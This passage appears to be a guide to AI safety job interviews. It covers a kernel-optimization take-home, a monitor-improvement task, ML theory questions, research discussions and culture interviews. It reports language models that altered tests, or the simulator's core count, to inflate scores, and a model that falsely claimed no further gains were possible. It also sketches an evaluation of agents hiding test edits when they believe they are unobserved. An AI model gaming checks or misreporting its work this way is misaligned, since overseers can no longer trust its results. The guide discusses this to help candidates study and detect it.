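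Vector operations provide a second speedup. Suppose the program has to add 1 to each of 256 numbers that are already in the chip's fast memory. Processing them one at a time takes 256 cycles. A vector operation processes eight numbers at once, so the program needs only 32 of them, and the chip can do six per cycle, which reduces the total to six cycles.

Simplifying the arithmetic also helps. One stage of the hash adds a constant to a number *a*, then adds *a* shifted left by three binary places, which is 8*a*. The total is 9*a* plus the constant, which the chip can calculate with one multiply-and-add instruction instead of three operations. This simplification works for three of the six stages.

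After these changes, memory loads limit the speed. Each of the 4,096 steps loads a number from the tree, and at two loads per cycle that takes at least 2,048 cycles, however well the arithmetic is packed. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) describes a first optimized version that took 2,107 cycles, 59 more than this minimum.

The program can get past this limit because the top of the tree has very few nodes. All 256 numbers start at the same node, and in the next round each is at one of only two nodes. The program can keep the values from the top four levels in fast memory and choose among them without loading anything. The numbers pass through those levels twice in 16 rounds, so this removes half of the loads and lowers the memory limit to 1,024 cycles. After several more improvements, the author reached 1,218 cycles.

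| Version | Cycles | Speed-up over the released start |
|---|---|---|
| Released starting program | 147,734 | 1 |
| Starting program of the two-hour test | 18,532 | 8 |
| A beginner's first version with vectors and packing | 4,485 | 33 |
| The same beginner's final version | 2,333 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session; about the best human result in two hours | 1,790 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 after 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 99 |
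| *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* | 1,218 | 121 |
| Claude Fable 5, one four-hour run | 999 | 148 |

The beginner's results are from *Optimizing a Kernel from 147,734 to 2,333 Cycles* (2026), whose author had never optimized a kernel before and relied heavily on language models to learn how. The table slightly overstates the Opus 4.5 results. The models began from the 18,532-cycle program, according to Anthropic's notes to the released version (2026), so their own gains were about tenfold and twelvefold.

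Anthropic invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code, but warned that new models might change what impresses it, and they have. The Fable 5 result appears in *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the rules page for a public leaderboard run by the investment firm Paradigm. A current model can beat 1,487 cycles alone in an afternoon, so a clear explanation of why each change worked would be better evidence of a candidate's skill than a score of 1,400.

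This content isn't useful for every safety role. Someone who will build evaluations at Apollo or METR doesn't need to study vector instructions for the interview. The method is more widely useful, which is to find what limits the result, change one thing, measure again, and check that the answer is still correct.

### A procedure for a two- to three-hour task

The following invented task is closer to safety research. The candidate receives 200 records of AI agents doing programming work, 20 of which contain sabotage, and a simple monitor, which is a language model instructed to flag suspicious records. The candidate has 150 minutes to improve the monitor.

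1. **Read and restate the goal (20 minutes).** Read ten records by hand and write the goal in two sentences. The assignment doesn't say how many false alarms are acceptable, so ask, or write down an assumption.
2. **Get a baseline (25 minutes).** Put half of the records aside, with 10 of the 20 sabotage cases among them, and run the original monitor on the rest. A monitor that never flags anything would be right about 90% of the records, so count missed sabotage and false alarms separately.
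3. **Choose one question (10 minutes).** For example, does the monitor catch more sabotage if it can see the agent's original instructions? Put other ideas in a list for the write-up.
4. **Do the work and keep checks (55 minutes).** Save every version's results, read the cases it gets wrong, and confirm that failed requests don't count as "no sabotage". When the new monitor is ready, run both versions once on the records set aside.
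5. **Write it up (30 minutes).** Start with the answer. If the old monitor caught 6 of the 10 remaining sabotage cases and the new one caught 8, say that the difference is only two records and could be chance. State what was not done, such as testing agents that know about the monitor.
6. **Check the submission (10 minutes).** Run the code from a clean copy and compare the output with the numbers in the text.

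The most common mistake in such a test is probably to try four ideas and finish none. A reviewer can learn much more from one completed comparison, even if the result is negative, than from four half-built monitors. Starting the write-up at a fixed time prevents this mistake.

Submitting AI output without checking it is a more serious failure, because it can make the whole result false. On the first day after Anthropic released its test, every submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. In one example Anthropic describes, the model writes code for several processor cores, gets no speedup, finds that the simulator has only one core, and raises that number as if correcting a bug. An inattentive candidate would mistake this for a successful optimization.

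If the employer allows AI, the candidate should tell the agent not to touch the tests or the data, then check that it obeyed. For Anthropic's test, two commands are enough:

```bash
git diff origin/main tests/        # should print nothing
python tests/submission_tests.py   # prints the valid score
```

Candidates should also be sceptical when an agent reports that no further improvement is possible, since Opus 4.5 did so and was wrong. A rough calculation of the limit, like the one for memory loads above, takes a few minutes and shows whether it is worth continuing.

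### The burden on candidates

Work tests take time, which is easiest to spare for people with savings, flexible jobs and no one to care for. Four take-homes of two and a half hours each add up to ten hours, and neither Apollo nor UK AISI mentions payment for them on its careers page. A two-day trial may require leave from a current job. The old METR trial of up to four weeks would have been impossible for many employed people, even with pay. Because of METR's visa restriction, some foreign candidates may also have to do the same work unpaid.

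The employers' best argument is that these tests find people whom a CV filter would reject, and Hume's undergraduates are the clearest example. But he describes the people Anthropic hired and has no comparable information about those it turned down, some of whom may have been just as good. Many candidates also worked past the original four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves, which is easier for someone with a free weekend.

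Two or three hours of unpaid work are usually worthwhile for a candidate with a thin CV, who would often otherwise be rejected without any chance to show ability. The argument is weaker for long trials, and weaker still for candidates with public code that an employer could read. Those candidates can reasonably ask whether their existing work could replace part of the process. METR says it can be flexible about the in-person trial, so a candidate who can't take two days off has good reason to ask for another arrangement before withdrawing.

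## Machine-learning questions, research discussions and motivation interviews

ML-fundamentals rounds, research discussions and motivation interviews consist mostly of conversation.

### ML-fundamentals rounds

A research-engineer candidate at Google DeepMind in London said in December 2025 that a machine-learning round covered optimization, regularization, loss functions and transformers (the neural-network design behind today's language models). The round also included practical questions about training and running models. Another candidate, who accepted an offer in Zürich in April 2026, reported theoretical questions about deep learning relevant to the job. Neither Glassdoor review names a team, so the company's safety team may ask about other things.

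These rounds used to be closer to an exam. Omar Reid passed DeepMind's two-hour quiz in June 2019 and described it in *How To Destroy the DeepMind Research Quiz*, published in Towards Data Science. The quiz covered computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning, and many questions were about definitions. By December 2022, a candidate found the interviews "more like conversations". Interviewers asked, for example, why the Taylor series contains 1/n! and how to adapt Newton's method to find a minimum. IGotAnOffer also reports that the quiz has become less rigid.

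IGotAnOffer gives an example of the depth interviewers now expect. Many candidates know that L1 regularization produces sparse models, in which many weights are exactly zero, but one candidate warned that they must also explain how the gradients cause this.

A candidate can give a full answer using only one weight, *w*. If the training loss without regularization is ½(w − a)², its minimum is at w = a. L1 regularization adds a penalty of λ|w| and L2 adds λw², where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

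With L1, the slope of the total loss is w − a + λ when *w* is positive. The slope is zero at w = a − λ, which is positive only if *a* is greater than λ. If *a* is between zero and λ, the loss rises as *w* moves right from zero. It also rises as *w* moves left from zero, because the slope there is w − a − λ, which is negative. The minimum is therefore at exactly w = 0.

With L2, the slope is w − a + 2λw, which reaches zero at w = a/(1 + 2λ). The weight shrinks but never becomes zero unless *a* is zero. With λ = 0.5, the results are:

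| Value from the data alone (*a*) | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

L1 pushes a tiny weight towards zero as hard as a large one, while L2 pushes less as the weight shrinks. The interviewer will probably then ask whether ordinary gradient descent reaches exactly zero. It usually doesn't. With *a* = 0.3 and a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.02 moves to −0.002 and then jumps back to 0.078. To get exact zeros, programs use an update that stops at zero instead of crossing it.

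Candidates may struggle to explain even topics they know from their own research. Silvia Sapora, who accepted a research-scientist job at DeepMind, writes in *ML Job Interviews* (2026) that she couldn't explain the difference between forward and reverse KL divergence, two ways of measuring how badly one probability distribution matches another, although she had dealt with it in two papers.

A small example would have been enough to show how forward and reverse KL differ. Suppose the true distribution gives A and C 49.5% each and B 1%. A broad model gives each a third, and a narrow model gives A 98% and the others 1% each. Forward KL averages log(true/model) over the true distribution. It is 0.36 for the broad model and 1.59 for the narrow one, which gives C only 1%. Reverse KL averages log(model/true) over the model's own distribution. It is 0.91 for the broad model, which gives the rare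 B a third, and 0.63 for the narrow one. Minimizing forward KL therefore favours covering all the likely outcomes, while minimizing reverse KL favours concentrating on one of them.

### OpenAI's reported rounds

Exponent, a firm that sells interview preparation, published the most detailed account of OpenAI's research-engineer rounds, the *OpenAI Research Engineer Interview Guide*. The guide reflects one candidate's experience, and Exponent warns that the rounds vary by team.

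The candidate's hardest round combined distributed computing with information theory. They had to implement `all_gather`, which gives every machine a copy of all the machines' data, over channels that corrupt messages. They then had to derive how many rounds of communication a given accuracy requires, and improve on that number.

A simpler, invented problem shows the kind of reasoning involved. A sender repeats one bit, each copy has a 10% chance of flipping, and the receiver takes the majority. How many copies are enough to keep the chance of an error below one in a million? Hoeffding's inequality limits the error to e^(−0.32n) for *n* copies, so 44 are enough. The tighter Chernoff bound, 0.6ⁿ, lowers that to 28. The candidate recommended a graduate course in information theory, but that is a lot of study to base on one report, so it makes sense to ask the recruiter first whether the team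 uses this round.

In another round, the candidate received about 300 lines of transformer code with four marked sections, each containing a bug. After fixing the bugs, they had to add KV caching, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens (pieces of text) so that the model doesn't recalculate them for each new token.

The following invented example has three faults, none of which produces an error message:

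```python
def attention(q, k, v):   # shape: batch, heads, tokens, d
    scores = q @ k.transpose(-2, -1)
    weights = scores.softmax(dim=-2)
    return weights @ v
```

The scores need dividing by the square root of *d*. The softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one, runs over the wrong dimension. There is also no causal mask, so each token can see the tokens after it. A corrected version is:

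```python
def attention(q, k, v):
    n, d = q.shape[-2:]
    scores = q @ k.transpose(-2, -1) / d**0.5
    future = torch.ones(n, n, dtype=torch.bool, device=q.device).triu(1)
    scores = scores.masked_fill(future, float("-inf"))
    return scores.softmax(dim=-1) @ v
```

A quick test is to change the last token and check that the outputs for earlier tokens stay the same. Either the missing mask or the wrong dimension would change them. Comparing the outputs with PyTorch's built-in attention function also catches the missing division. For KV caching, the equivalent test is whether the model gives the same outputs with and without the cache.

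Sapora found debugging especially hard to practise because language models couldn't reliably write convincing bugs. She recommends reviewing old code, either one's own or a friend's. Another option is to have a friend change one line of a working program. Her list of things to write from scratch includes a transformer, a training loop, the forward and backward passes of a small network, and flash attention, a memory-saving version of attention. Flash attention matters much less for a job building evaluations.

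### A training run that does not learn

Interviewers may also describe a training run whose loss stays flat and ask what the candidate would check. A sensible order starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Print one batch exactly as the model receives it and compare the inputs with the labels. For a language model, each label should be the next token.
2. Look at the loss before training starts. A model that guesses evenly among 10 classes has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. A much higher number suggests a fault in the loss function or the initial weights.
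3. Train on only eight examples, without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). The loss should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, more data won't help.
4. If that test fails, take one training step and check that the gradients are finite and the weights have changed. Perhaps the optimizer never received some of the weights.
5. Try learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.
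6. Return to the full dataset and restore dropout, low-precision arithmetic and multiple processors one at a time.

The candidate should say what each result would rule out. Someone who starts by suggesting a different architecture has skipped the most likely causes.

### Research discussions

The best guide to research discussions in AI safety is a 2026 post by Yong, a machine-learning researcher and former Astra Fellow, and Joseph, who manages research programmes at Constellation, the nonprofit that runs the Astra Fellowship. They describe three kinds of question: open-ended brainstorms, questions of research taste, and questions about the candidate's own work. Their advice is personal opinion, and they provide no data on who gets hired.

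In a brainstorm, the interviewer gives the candidate a vague problem that may have no correct answer. Yong and Joseph recommend that candidates restate the problem, identify what they need to know first, propose a concrete first step and name the uncertainties. An answer is weak if it recites the right concepts but shows none of the candidate's own thinking.

One of their prompts is to design an evaluation that detects deceptive alignment. The term usually means that a model behaves well in training and tests because it expects this to protect some other goal it has. Nobody can observe a goal directly, so the candidate needs to test for a behaviour that the hypothesis predicts. For example, a deceptive model might break rules and hide it more often when it has reason to believe nobody will check.

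To test this, the candidate could give an AI agent 400 programming tasks, each with an explicit rule against editing the tests. The instructions for a random half would mention that an engineer reads every log, and the rest would mention that logging is off. The outcome is the number of runs in which the agent edits the tests and leaves this out of its final report. Whoever marks the runs shouldn't know which instructions the agent received.

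Suppose the agent does this in 20 of 200 runs with logging off and 8 of 200 with review. The rates are 10% and 4%, a difference of 6 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200), or about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. The difference is probably real, but it could be very small.

Several other explanations need attention before anyone mentions deception:

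- The agent may read "logging is off" as permission to ignore the rule. A third set of runs could turn logging off and repeat the rule.
- The agent may recognize both versions as tests. A deceptive model would then behave well in both, so finding no difference would be weak evidence of safety.
- The runs may not be independent. If each group of 200 consists of ten attempts at 20 tasks, and attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.2, the interval widens to about −2 to 14.

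The candidate should also say in advance what would change their mind. If the difference disappears when the instructions repeat the rule, permission is the better explanation. If it remains, and the agent denies the edits when someone asks directly, deception becomes more plausible. Even then, the agent may have learned from human writing that people cut corners when unsupervised.

A weak answer to the same prompt might define deceptive alignment correctly, then propose interpretability, red teaming and monitoring of the model's reasoning without saying what any of them would measure. A strong answer covers much less, but is specific enough that a colleague could start work on it that afternoon. It might begin, "I'll test one prediction, that the model hides rule-breaking more when it thinks nobody is looking. My biggest worry is that it can tell this is a test, so I'd first read 20 runs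 for signs of that."

Interviewers often push back to see how the candidate responds. Yong and Joseph advise candidates to change their position only if the objection is good. If the interviewer suggests that the agent took the sentence about logging as permission, the candidate should agree and add the third set of runs. If the interviewer says that 10% is too low to matter, the candidate can point out that it would mean 1,000 hidden violations in 10,000 tasks.

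### Research taste and past work

For questions of taste, such as which problems are most neglected, Yong and Joseph suggest preparing one or two research directions to defend from first principles. Candidates should also know the team's agenda, since interviewers may be judging how well a candidate's interests fit it.

Farquhar and Shah published an account of the Google DeepMind safety team's approach, partly to attract people who are broadly enthusiastic about it. They write that the team prefers producing evidence on disputed questions to advocacy, and focuses on much more capable future systems. A candidate who proposes demonstrating a current model's failure should therefore explain what it would reveal about later models. Farquhar and Shah also acknowledge a drawback of the approach: the team has probably been late to useful work on present systems. A candidate who thinks this drawback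 is too serious can raise it as a well-informed disagreement.

Interviewers discussing past work often ask what the candidate would do differently and which experiments they would add with more time. An engineer who built the infrastructure for someone else's experiment should still be able to explain the experiment's research question, weakest assumption and most surprising result. According to Exponent, OpenAI's version of this round is a 60-minute presentation with slides, and projects with many users tend to be well received. Most safety experiments have no users, so a candidate presenting one could instead describe the number of runs or the computing problems.

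Yong and Joseph think practising with a person is more useful than practising with an AI model, because human interviewers behave very differently. But Sapora practised with language models before each interview and found that their questions often overlapped with the real ones. A model is good enough for rehearsing facts and derivations, but a friend who knows the subject is better for practising how to respond to pushback.

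### Motivation interviews

There are more public accounts of Anthropic's "culture interview" than of any other motivation round. The Decoder, summarizing Bloomberg Businessweek, reports that interviewers ask about values, worldview and ethical dilemmas. The interview is more intense than similar ones at other companies, and a candidate who fails it has almost no chance of being hired. Anthropic also expects candidates to think critically about the company itself.

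One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which may explain the difference. Candidates also have to describe a moral dilemma they have faced. Exponent lists reported questions about criticisms of Anthropic's direction and about what the candidate would do if the work conflicted with their morals.

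The question about stock has become less abstract since Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price. Sums this large give an employer good reason to ask about motives, but they also encourage applicants to say what they think the employer wants to hear.

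Other employers use the term "mission alignment". Apollo Research uses it to mean an authentic motivation to work on AI safety, including scheming and loss of control, and assesses it in the screening call and the final interview with leadership. Farquhar and Shah ask for more specific beliefs. People on their team accept that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to act, but the two report "significant disagreement within the team" about the details and the best plan.

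### Commitment or agreement

Motivation interviews could select for commitment, meaning a willingness to work hard on the problem and make sacrifices for it, or for agreement with the employer's opinions. Apollo's definition concerns commitment. Google DeepMind's safety team wants both commitment and agreement about the risk, but says it leaves room for disagreement about what to do. This is reasonable, because a team can't get much done if it has to debate every week whether its subject matters.

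Anthropic is harder to judge. On its careers page, it tells staff to assume good intentions in disagreements, but also describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), the Washington Post reported a less open culture in which staff treat certain beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. A hiring manager told an unsuccessful candidate that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

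That text message is one person's description, possibly a joke, and doesn't show that interviewers reject dissenters. But selecting for agreement is a serious risk for any safety team, because people who agree on the main questions may all miss the same mistake, and finding mistakes is much of their job. It also favours candidates who have learned the right phrases, which paid coaches can teach.

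### Answering with doubts

Candidates with doubts should work out what they doubt before the interview. Someone unsure that AGI will arrive soon could say, "I think AGI is probably decades away, but I'd give it perhaps a one-in-five chance of arriving in the next few years, and too few people are preparing for that." This answer is truthful and gives a reason to do the work. Someone who thinks the risk is entirely imaginary would probably be unhappy on Google DeepMind's safety team, and should find that out before joining.

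Candidates who raise doubts about the employer need to give a specific example. Someone interviewing at Anthropic might worry that building frontier models to make them safer also speeds up the race to build them. They could explain what evidence would make them more or less worried, and why they still want the job.

Axios reports that an anonymous poster on the workplace site Blind answered the question about stock by telling the interviewer they would not be happy if it went to zero. The poster wanted to do good while building a lasting business, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Wanting both is respectable, but the question was about what happens when the two conflict. A fuller answer, if true, would be, "I'd be upset, and it would change my family's plans. I'd still support the decision if the evidence of danger was strong, and I'd want to see that evidence." Candidates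 who would not support the decision should say so, even if they lose the offer.

Anthropic describes its interviews as a two-way conversation, so candidates can also find out how the company handles disagreement. They could ask about a recent decision that changed because an employee objected. A detailed answer would be better evidence than a list of company values.
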